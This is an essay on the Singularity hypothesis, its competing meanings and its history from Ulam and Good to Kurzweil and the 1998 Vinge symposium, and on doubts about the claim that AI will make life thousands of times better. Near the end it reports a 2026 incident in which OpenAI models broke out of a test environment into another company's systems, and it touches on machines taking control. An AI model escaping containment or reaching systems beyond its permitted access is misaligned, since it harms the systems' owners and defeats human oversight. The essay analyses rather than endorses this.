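# The Singularity hypothesis and the claim that advanced AI will improve human life by many orders of magnitude

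## The claim and the steps of the argument for it

The Singularity hypothesis is the claim that accelerating growth in some quantity, usually machine intelligence, will cause a break in human history. In the most common version, AI systems become good enough to do AI research. They produce more capable systems, which do the research better, and soon machines far surpass the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. Writers use "Singularity" for several different events, but most of them would result from a runaway process roughly like this one.

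Many people who accept the Singularity hypothesis also accept the benefit claim, which is that runaway growth in machine intelligence will make human life hundreds or thousands of times better, or more. How intelligent machines become, how fast technology and economic output grow, and how well people live are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the other two. It is easy to move from the hypothesis to the benefit claim because a machine that can out-think every scientist alive sounds like one that would cure cancer.

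### What the optimists promise

The best-known optimist is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the questions and answers that accompany the book, he explains the Singularity by predicting that machine intelligence will match ours within a quarter of a century and then far exceed it. He also predicts that tiny robots throughout our bodies and brains will overcome pollution and poverty and provide "vastly extended longevity" and full-immersion virtual reality. In his article *Reinventing humanity*, he predicts that illness as we know it will disappear, nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules) will help to end hunger and poverty, and "we will be able to live as long as we choose". He then writes, "The coming into being of such a world is, in essence, the Singularity."

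That last sentence makes the benefit claim part of the definition. If "the Singularity" means the arrival of a world without illness or want, then the definition already settles whether it will be good for us, and runaway machine intelligence that killed everyone would not count as the Singularity.

Kurzweil also makes numerical predictions, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter about him, quotes two of them. He predicts that by 2045 humans will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, and that the twenty-first century will bring something like 20,000 years' worth of technological progress instead of 100, a speed-up of 200 times. For how people will live, he gives a list instead of numbers: no disease, no poverty, very long lives, and funnier and sexier people. An end to disease would be wonderful, but nothing on the list shows whether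 it would make a life twice as good or a thousand times as good.

Other proponents are more guarded. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asks what might happen in areas such as health, poverty and governance in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He calls his predictions radical by most standards other than those of "sci-fi 'singularity' visions", and says that all of it could easily be wrong.

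Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, set out nearly the whole sequence from advanced AI to better lives. In their scenario, cheap machines can do almost all human labour, including research, and quickly build better versions of themselves. This speeds up other technology, raises economic growth rates, "plausibly by several orders of magnitude", and makes possible "great improvements in health, lifespan, and subjective well-being". The paper assumes this sequence without arguing for it, and asks what governments should do if it holds.

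The hypothesis is coherent without any of these promises, because greater intelligence need not benefit those who lack it. Humans are far more intelligent than chimpanzees, for example, and chimpanzees are no better off for it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the word for a chain in which each generation of machines builds a more intelligent one, and his definition doesn't mention human welfare. The Singularity Institute, a research group that took an intelligence explosion very seriously, declined the job of "foretelling that it will go well or poorly", reasoning that if the outcome were certain there would be no point in trying to change it. Even the essay *Engineering Utopia*, which expects benefits beyond present imagination, expects them from a "successful" intelligence explosion and accepts that nothing in physics stops humanity from failing and dying.

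### Where the idea came from

This use of the word goes back to *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating pace of technology and of changes in how people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam gives the subject one sentence, which doesn't mention superhuman machines or promise any benefit. It comes straight after von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science, so the mood is, if anything, uneasy.

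In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should at some stage "expect the machines to take control" (cited in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave the classic statement of the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to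 tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's article opens by declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or six orders of magnitude more. He justified this value by the chance that the machine would let humanity survive indefinitely, not by a rise in anyone's standard of living. He also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", so the machine might instead be worth minus a megakeynes, and that the human race might "become redundant".

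Good's predicted dates were inaccurate. According to the chapter on Kurzweil, he guessed in 1962 that a computer able to design a better computer would probably exist by 1978. In the 1965 article, he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but nobody built one.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, called the idea "the Singularity", with a capital letter. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The essay is less optimistic than later versions of the idea. Vinge says the era after the Singularity could be "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility and perhaps not the scariest. He complains that Good avoided the most disturbing consequence, which is that a machine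 with superhuman intelligence would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge also describes a way advanced AI could greatly benefit people, but he rejects it as a plan. He imagines "a willing slave, who has 1000 times your capabilities in every way", able to satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. He thinks rules strict enough to keep the slave willing would also make it less able than an unrestricted machine, and that competition between people would favour the unrestricted one. The later annotated version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), describes the best case as a golden age in which immortality is achievable. Even in that case, he finds the new era "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

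Of the early writers, Ulam expressed neither hope nor warning, Good expressed both, and Vinge mostly warned. The confident promise comes from Kurzweil, though even his 2005 book has a chapter on the "deeply intertwined promise and peril" of the new technologies. Two of his forecasts prove very little, but they illustrate how AI can advance as predicted without the predicted improvement in human life. In 1990 he said a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 2009, according to the critical chapter, he said that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty, which does not seem to have happened.

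### Orders of magnitude and rates of growth

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. "Many orders of magnitude" should mean at least three, which is a thousandfold improvement.

Something that grows by a constant percentage grows exponentially, and each doubling takes the same time. The chapter on Kurzweil illustrates this with one person who receives a dollar a day and a friend who starts with one dollar and doubles it daily. On the third day they have $3 and $4, and on the eleventh they have $11 and $1,024. The friend's money has then doubled ten times, and any quantity that doubles ten times grows by about three orders of magnitude. A quantity that grows at a yearly rate r takes ln F / ln(1 + r) years to grow by a factor F.

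| Growth | Doubling time | Years to tenfold | Years to a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 35 years | about 116 | about 350 |
| 30 percent a year | 2.6 years | about 9 | about 26 |
| Doubling every two years (41 percent a year) | 2 years | about 7 | about 20 |

Income per person in rich countries has grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run. Economists begin to call growth explosive at about 30% a year. Moore's law is Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles every two years.

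An increase in computing power may not improve human life by the same factor. In 1968 Kurzweil got access to what was then the most powerful computer in New England, which had a million bytes of memory. A laptop with 16 gigabytes has about 16,000 times as much, a gain of more than four orders of magnitude within one lifetime. Life has improved since 1968, but few people would say it is 16,000 times better.

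Claims about levels and claims about rates are also easy to confuse. Bostrom and colleagues apply their "several orders of magnitude" to the growth rate. If world output grows at 3 percent a year, a rate two orders of magnitude higher is 300 percent, at which the economy quadruples every year and grows a thousandfold in about five years. An economy that stays at 3 percent also grows a thousandfold, but takes about 234 years. Some proponents expect the percentage itself to keep rising, which would make growth hyperbolic rather than exponential.

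### The argument in four premises

Here is the case for the benefit claim, one step at a time:

1. AI takes over the research that improves AI, and its capability accelerates.
2. This speeds up technology and economic output generally.
3. The new technology and output make lives better by orders of magnitude.
4. People receive those gains, rather than losing them to catastrophe or exclusion.

Premise 1 is Good's argument, and the chapter on Kurzweil gives a worked example. Suppose the first human-level AI took people thirty years to build, and a smarter successor would take the same people sixty. If the first AI does the work instead, at far more than human speed, the sixty years might shrink to one year or a few days, and the successor would be faster still. This leads to an intelligence explosion only if the AIs' research speed grows by more than the difficulty of the research. If each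 generation were ten times faster at design work but faced a problem a hundred times harder, each round would take ten times longer than the last.

Premise 2 extends the argument from computers to laboratories, factories and building sites. The reasoning is that the supply of research and skilled labour limits how fast people can make nearly everything, so a cheap and unlimited supply of both should speed up nearly all production. But production may also be limited by things that intelligence cannot speed up.

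Economic forecasts alone cannot establish premise 3, because it concerns the value of the output to the people who live with it. The premise requires a scale on which "a thousand times better" means something, and gains large enough to rank high on that scale. Premise 4 concerns whether people receive the benefits, which depends on whether humans keep control of the machines, whether they avoid destroying themselves with the new technology, and who owns the proceeds.

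All four premises are matters of degree. A thousandfold gain in machine capability might produce a thirtyfold gain in output, which might make people's lives twice as good. Capability, output and welfare would all have risen, but the claim that life will improve by many orders of magnitude would still be far from true.

Doubts about the premises also compound. If, for illustration, someone gives each of the four premises an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, they should give all four together a chance of about 41 percent. That figure covers only this route to large benefits, which might also come by another.

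### What remains if a premise fails

If AI never takes over its own research, as premise 1 says it will, the gains could still come, but the argument gives no reason to expect them within a few decades. Output per person that grows by 2 percent a year reaches a thousandfold in about 350 years, provided growth lasts that long. AI could be extremely useful even without runaway improvement. Vinge sketched a future in which hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work. He thought people would probably look back on it as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress.

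The runaway in machine intelligence could happen without the rest of the world keeping up. Machines in data centres might far surpass us while new medicines still had to go through trials that are slow because human bodies are slow. This would be a sort of Singularity, but patients might hardly notice it. The forum essay *Positive visions for AI* accepts the general principle that good enough AI will accelerate all technology, but says there is a real chance that direct benefits to human biology will lag behind AI's other effects.

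If premise 3 fails, technology and output multiply and people receive their share, but their lives improve by much less than output does. In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected something like this from technical progress without superhuman minds: "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". People would have run out of ways to turn more riches into better lives.

Premise 4 could fail suddenly if everyone died, even if the first two premises were true and the potential for better lives were as large as Kurzweil believes. Bostrom and colleagues, who describe great benefits from AI, also think it plausible that the risk of destruction by AI, including human extinction, would not be very small. They add that superintelligent machines might help somebody discover a cheap "doomsday device", and that developers racing to be first might skimp on safety.

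Survival does not guarantee the gains either. *Better Futures*, an essay series by the research group Forethought, separates "Surviving", which means avoiding extinction or permanent loss of control, from "Flourishing", which means how good the future is if we avoid both. It argues that flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem, though probably the harder one to make progress on. A few people might take most of the gains. Vinge feared that raising the intelligence of individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite". Some people may also die too soon to benefit. Bostrom and colleagues point out that for anyone who cares about their own or their family's survival, the value of superintelligence may depend heavily on whether it arrives while they are still alive.

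## What "the Singularity" means, and the objections to the term

People need to know which event "the Singularity" refers to before they can judge whether it would make life better. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings. One is progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which he says few people, if any, find plausible. Another is the moment when progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down. So two people who both predict "the Singularity" can disagree about whether progress will keep speeding up or start to slow down.

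Sandberg finds three main groups among the nine. Nick Bostrom had pointed them out in 1998, but the clearest statement of them is a 2007 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky gives each group a modest "core claim" and a much more ambitious "strong claim".

### Three meanings

Yudkowsky associates one meaning of "the Singularity", accelerating change, with Kurzweil. Its core claim is that change speeds up because technology helps to make more technology, so people are wrong to expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a new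 technology will arrive.

Kurzweil calls his version the "law of accelerating returns". As Sandberg describes it, each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, which are used to create the next stage. Success also attracts more resources, so the growth rate itself rises. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but Kurzweil expects another to replace it and keep the growth going.

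Vinge uses "the Singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. Yudkowsky calls this the "event horizon", after the boundary around a black hole that light cannot escape. The core claim is that humans have been the most intelligent beings on Earth for the last hundred thousand years, that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting world will be stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move would have to play chess at least as well as Deep Blue.

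"The Singularity" can mean an intelligence explosion, which is Good's idea and the sense Yudkowsky himself uses. The core claim is that smarter minds design still smarter ones, in a loop that needn't start with AI. People with brains linked directly to computers might use their improved minds to design better links. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The process would then continue up to the limits of physics and produce minds orders of magnitude more powerful than ours.

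An explosion requires each improvement to lead to more than one further improvement. If each leads to 0.9 of another, a single improvement starts a series that adds up to 10 as it dies out. If each leads to 1.1, then after fifty rounds a round brings about 117 times as much improvement as the first one did, and the number keeps rising. A small difference in how hard the research is could therefore decide whether an explosion happens.

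### Where the strong claims collide

All three core claims could easily be true together, but the strong claims conflict with each other. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the computers of 2099. The forecast is unjustified if the future after that arrival is absolutely unpredictable. It is far too slow if there is an intelligence explosion, because minds that run at the speed of transistors will improve computers faster than Moore's law predicts.

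The idea of an intelligence explosion also conflicts with the idea of a limit to prediction. Anyone who says that self-improving machines will keep improving until they reach the limits of physics is making an important prediction about a period that is supposed to be unpredictable.

This matters for the benefit claim because popular versions of it use all three meanings at once. For example, someone might promise that life will be a thousand times better by 2045. Predicting the date requires smooth curves that forecasters can extend. The thousandfold improvement is much easier to believe if there is an intelligence explosion, but an explosion would break those curves. Promising anything about life after 2045 also means rejecting the limit to prediction.

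In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) tries to restore a single concept of the singularity. Having edited a large collection of essays on the subject with colleagues, he concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of the century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The acceleration can be in almost any quantity, from computing power per dollar to economic output. The discontinuity is a turning point in human history that might last a few hours or several decades. Eden and his colleagues left superintelligence out of an earlier version of the definition because they thought the rest implied it.

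Yudkowsky's three meanings are separate theses, so a person can accept one and reject the others, but Eden's definition combines three features and requires all of them. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts the acceleration and expects superintelligence, but he thinks its arrival would be no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier steps in the growth of complexity. He is therefore a critic of the Singularity under Eden's definition, although he believes in at least one of Yudkowsky's versions.

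Eden's definition also leaves out Good's feedback loop. If human engineers built a superintelligence and history changed course as a result, that could count as a singularity in Eden's sense even if no machine had improved itself. The philosopher David Thorstad, who is sceptical of the whole hypothesis, describes the discontinuity as a point beyond which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. This is more specific than saying that human affairs could not continue as before, and it leaves open whether our fate would be good.

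Eden adds that all these accounts describe one of two very different scenarios. In one, superintelligent machines appear, and writers often treat this as a threat to human existence. In the other, humans merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves, and writers usually expect the end of disease, ageing and hunger. Most of the benefits Kurzweil lists belong to the merger scenario. But most of the evidence that people now cite for the Singularity is about machines, such as their progress in mathematics, and this does very little to show that humans are about to merge with them.

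### Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress

Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress is the best-known attempt to quantify accelerating change. The figure follows if the rate of progress doubles every decade and each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then runs at 2 times the starting rate, the second at 4 times, and the tenth at 1,024 times. The ten rates add up to 2,046, and each lasts ten years, so the century contains 20,460 years of progress at the starting rate.

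The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If we count each decade at its starting rate, we get 10,230 years. If the rate doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, we get only 1,240. In the original calculation, the final decade accounts for 10,240 of the 20,460 years, so half of the predicted progress comes from the part of the curve furthest from any data.

A bigger problem is that a "year of progress" has no agreed meaning. Suppose it means a 2 percent rise in economic output, about what an ordinary year brings. If the rises compound, 20,000 years of progress would multiply output by about 10<sup>172</sup>. That won't happen, since the observable universe contains only roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. If each year instead adds 2 percent of the starting output, output ends up about 401 times as large as it was at the start. Both readings are reasonable, and their results differ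 by about 169 orders of magnitude.

The answer changes with the measure of progress. If a year of medical progress adds two months to life expectancy, then 20,000 such years add more than 3,000 years. If progress is measured in new patents, 20,000 years' worth might have no effect on how anyone lives. Kurzweil's number compares one rate of progress with another, and it can't be turned into a claim about human lives until somebody specifies what those rates measure.

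To show that progress accelerates, Kurzweil and others chart milestones, such as the first mammals, humans and computers, and point out that the gaps between them get shorter. One objection is that somebody living today picked the milestones. If someone picks one important event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and one each from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, each gap will be about a tenth as long as the one before it, whatever the events were. A scholar in the year 1500 who picked events at the same intervals before his own time would have found that history was accelerating towards 1500.

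The AI researcher Alexander Chislenko made a related complaint in 1998. He thought people pay most attention to whichever quantity is just about to peak. They worried about population until its growth slowed, then turned to energy use, then expansion into space, then computer speed. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

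Some of the evidence for acceleration doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) compares how long the human economy has taken, at different times, to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. In early prehistory this took about a million years. By 5000 BC it took two centuries, and today it takes about ninety minutes. So the core claim about accelerating change looks right over the long run. But three estimates spread over hundreds of thousands of years don't give a smooth curve that could predict when something will be invented, and Bostrom says he puts little weight on the pattern.

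### Whether anyone can see past it

Optimists contradict themselves if they define the Singularity as the point beyond which nothing can be predicted and also claim that life after it will be wonderful. Under that definition, nobody can know whether it will be better or worse than life now.

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes the economist Robin Hanson's attempt to find out how seriously to take the limit. He thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to test anything, so in 1998 he invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each one. Good was invited but did not submit a criticism. Two weeks of open argument followed in September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

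Bostrom distinguished extremely fast change, which he called "verticality", from the creation of superintelligence and from unpredictability. He then asked what we should say if change was fast and superintelligence arrived, but people had predicted the results quite well. We could say that there had been no Singularity, or that Vinge had been wrong about what it was like. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but said people needed to settle it to avoid talking past each other.

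Bostrom (1997) had already suggested an answer in *Re: Black Goo*, a message to a mailing list. He pointed out that if the Singularity is defined by the failure of prediction, whether it occurs depends on who is predicting. If he found a way to say something meaningful about the future of intelligence, the Singularity would not occur for him, even if machines transformed the world exactly as everybody else expected. He proposed calling the limit to prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the burst of change.

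Bostrom also argued in the symposium that if nobody could foresee any consequences of what we do now, there would be no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. But he thought some things were foreseeable. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected its creators to have a large say in its values, from which we could predict a lot about the world it would build.

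Vinge had compared humans trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans have language and a general ability to reason. He thought the future only gets harder to see the further ahead we look, as usual, and isn't hidden behind Vinge's "opaque wall". The programmer Hal Finney thought that even the animals in such comparisons do better than people assume. In the selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he notes that butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and that lice and cockroaches have prospered alongside us for a very long time. They know nothing about our thoughts, but they are "programmed" well enough to cope with the parts of our behaviour that matter to them.

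The physicist Michael Nielsen added that a prediction doesn't have to be certain to be useful. We only need reasons to think some futures more likely than others, and the laws of physics give us some. For example, a superintelligence presumably couldn't send signals faster than light either.

Vinge still had an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he said that a more level-headed view had come to seem more and more plausible to him. He settled on the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson (1998) said in a message to the list, *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, that it was hard to object much to that.

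The weaker claim is compatible with optimism. A spectator who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat an amateur, because the spectator knows that it plays to win. Similarly, if we knew that a superintelligence was trying to improve human lives, we could expect them to improve without knowing how. But if we don't know its goal, we can't infer from its enormous ability how we will fare. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes unpredictability in its definition, and argues that we can still expect the changes to be profound. That seems right, but profound changes could include human extinction.

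### The argument about timing

Hanson thought the real disagreement in 1998 was about speed. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that, given another billion years, our descendants might build superhuman machines and become very hard for us to imagine. Vinge claimed that the machines would probably appear within a few decades, and transform themselves and the world a few years later. Hanson wanted an argument for why such changes would happen that quickly.

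Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die, which takes generations. Humans can test ideas in their heads and reject bad ones before acting on them, so they adapt thousands of times faster. Vinge expected computers to run such simulations faster than brains can, leading to another jump in the speed of adaptation.

Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when the processors involved get faster. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that it had hardly sped up over the last century, when computer processors became vastly faster. He also argued that cheaper thinking would cut some production costs once, causing a single jump in output rather than permanently faster growth.

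Finney replied that computers had perhaps not yet reached the scale at which they make a difference. He suggested that in a few decades most of the thinking power on Earth could be in machines. Hanson answered that even if this was right, it implied an economy that doubled about every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Such growth would easily qualify as explosive, and it would be by far the greatest boom in history even if it fell short of what Vinge described.

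Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, objected that a superintelligence would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, and get the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own pace. He expected superintelligence to be hard to reach, and its effects to be gradual even if it appeared suddenly. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote. Vinge answered with the same analogy, and added that he hoped for a slow transition because it would be "ever so much safer."

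After ten days of discussion, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of further technical progress, and it would lead to forms of progress that we would find harder to understand than those of the past. Neither point is about how fast this would happen. Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing that he would not elaborate on or defend.

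Hanson had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid a Singularity "that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, replied that Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it, and that they should instead discuss what would actually happen on Earth.

I think Hanson was right about the concept, since it is much less radical without a claim about speed. Someone who thinks superhuman machines will arrive in the year 5000 and change the world over several centuries could accept most of it. His two counterexamples show that faster processors don't automatically mean faster progress, but they don't rule out a fast transition, since the processors of the twentieth century couldn't do research on their own. Vinge's best guess at the time was a very fast takeoff. He thought the second most likely outcome was no Singularity, because people would fail to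 manage the complexity of their own software.

### A single date, and the end of the world

Many people take "the Singularity" to mean a single event that will happen on a particular day, partly because the word sounds mathematical, even though an exponential curve has no singular point. Sandberg complains that critics assume a technological singularity must involve something infinite, and then dismiss it as physically impossible. In 1998 Vinge agreed that this association with infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness, since he had never meant that anything would become infinite.

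Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained that he chose the word by analogy with places in mathematics where regularity breaks down and places in physics where the rules change profoundly. He also joked that it was "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism". He distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours, from a soft takeoff, which would last for years and might leave people unable to agree on when it began or ended. A soft takeoff would still be a real event, just as the industrial revolution was, even though historians can't give a starting date for it.

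A more popular objection is that the Singularity resembles a religious belief. As critics usually describe it, a chosen generation sees the present age end, and then a higher intelligence abolishes death and poverty. Eden counts Diane Proudfoot, Selmer Bringsjord and Bringsjord's colleagues among the critics who see the Singularity as a religious idea. The idea is also mocked as "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief among some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. Some participants in the 1998 symposium had made the comparison to religion too. Sandberg had complained that believers end discussions by saying that nobody can predict the world after the Singularity, much as Christians end them by saying "It is the Will of God".

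The science fiction writer David Brin placed the Singularity in a long history of hopes that knowledge would lift people to a higher state. His examples were Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, the promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter, and the space colonies of the 1970s. He then said he believed a singularity was highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". An awful alternative is not evidence that a singularity is likely, and Brin's reasoning is itself an example of the hopeful thinking he had described.

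The standard reply is that a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, their warning would sound like a prophecy of the end of the world, but it would be foolish to ignore it for that reason. Comparing Kurzweil to a prophet doesn't show whether AI systems can improve themselves, which depends on computers and research. Yudkowsky was so tired of the comparison that he listed a "dreaded fourth meaning" of the word, in which the Singularity is a huge nerd thing that crazy people believe in.

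I don't think the reply fully answers the objection. If an idea satisfies a deep wish, people will tend to believe it whether or not it is true, so the number and enthusiasm of its believers are weaker evidence than usual. Vinge suspected that he himself had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. He also noticed that followers of many successful ideologies have described what they wanted as both good and inevitable, whether or not it was either. The warning also applies to predictions of doom, since religions have plenty of those, but it applies especially to the benefit claim, because people would most like that part to be true.

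### Why Bostrom and the Singularity Institute dropped the word

In 1997 Bostrom wanted to keep the word "singularity" and give it one clear meaning, but by the time he wrote *Superintelligence* he had given up. He writes there that people have used the word confusedly in many different senses, and that it has picked up "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of those senses had nothing to do with his argument, so he thought he could be clearer without the word. He kept one idea, the intelligence explosion, and in particular the prospect that it would produce machine superintelligence. He didn't want his case to rest on historical growth curves or readers to assume that he was promising paradise.

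Other people who took the intelligence explosion seriously made the same choice. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, a draft book chapter, lists accelerating change, the limit to prediction and the intelligence explosion as things "technological singularity" has come to mean, then discusses only the explosion. The Singularity Institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute without having to change its subject, because it had defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", which describes machine intelligence research with a very ambitious goal.

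### The announcements of 2026

While researchers moved away from the word, the heads of AI companies took it up. The journalist Harsh Shivam reports their statements in *AI singularity explained*. On 20 May 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. On 22 July, Elon Musk wrote, "We are in the Singularity". In a podcast released on 25 July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We're now, like, in the singularity". Altman also expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

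If they mean accelerating change, the claim has some support. Shivam reports that in March 2024 AI agents could complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a human expert about four minutes. By early 2026 they could do the same with tasks that would take an expert roughly twelve hours, about 180 times longer. But on this meaning July was not special. Kurzweil thinks that technology has been accelerating since the first tools, so a person could have said "we are in the Singularity" just as accurately in 1900.

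If "the Singularity" means the limit to prediction, Altman contradicts himself, because he then predicts that the results will be hugely positive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Kurzweil's version, an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict, with Altman's, in which people stay in control and daily life still seems normal. In Altman's version, every new AI ability can count as a sign that the transformation has begun, and it is hard to think of anything that would count as a sign that it hasn't.

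The intelligence explosion is the meaning that people can check most directly, by seeing whether AI systems are building their own successors without human direction. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman described only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which he said was not the same as an AI system updating its own code completely autonomously. According to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked whether the Singularity had arrived, answered, "No, and nor does Altman". Russell pointed out that Altman expected AI to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who is if anything more worried about AI than Russell, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

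Bostrom was more cautious. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared the Singularity to falling into a very large black hole. The traveller crosses the event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, but everything still seems the same, so we might already have crossed over without knowing it. If nobody can feel the crossing, though, Altman's sense that "this is the moment" isn't evidence of one. Bostrom also made claims that are easier to check. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, and he compared working with a current system to having a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day, because it still can't go on learning from experience.

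Some of the excitement came from an incident earlier in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident, though alarming, has little to do with any of the three meanings. Brian Jackson, a research director at a technology consultancy, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still trying to complete a task humans had set and had not begun to choose their own goals. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft of the University of Cambridge blames incompetence, saying the models weren't properly contained.

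The two South African experts whom TechCentral consulted both accept recursive self-improvement as the test of whether the Singularity has started, but they disagree about whether AI has met it, a question that evidence could settle. Steven Boykey Sidley thinks that the next version of the AI model Claude will be "designed and written by" Claude, with humans playing only a minor part, and that the Singularity has therefore started. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, does not think that AI has met the test.

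Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most careful of the declarations in October. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) contains a lecture he gave to economists and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he told them. Unlike Altman, he defines the term. He means that AI systems drastically speed up science and technology as a whole, until humans find it hard to keep up. His evidence is that in 2026 AI systems contributed core insights to proposed solutions to longstanding mathematical problems, helped design new drugs and viruses, and operated laboratory equipment.

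Clark's definition is closest to accelerating change, although he supports it with a quotation from Vinge about what happens when "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". His examples show AI making important contributions to research, but not yet driving progress across science. He also says that AI is "contributing to its own development", which is a weaker claim than Good's loop. He called the lecture *Inside the Event Horizon*, but in it he describes what he expects to find there, including better health and more time with the people we love, so he can't believe in the strong version of the limit to prediction. He presents these benefits as something people have to work for, and also warns of "potentially great peril". He acknowledges that he is helping to make AI as well as describing it.

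"The Singularity" has now nearly become a name for everything dramatic about AI. In November, Fortune ran a package of articles titled "Welcome to the Singularity". One of them, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), collects the views of six prominent people on whether we can give AI good values, whether we should merge our brains with it, and whether it will be conscious. A reader could answer all three questions without learning whether progress is accelerating, whether the future has become unpredictable, or whether machines have begun to build better machines.

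### What the replacement terms keep and drop

People can avoid most of the confusion by naming the particular claim they mean. Several narrower terms exist, and each leaves out some of what "the Singularity" suggests.

| Term | What it keeps | What it drops |
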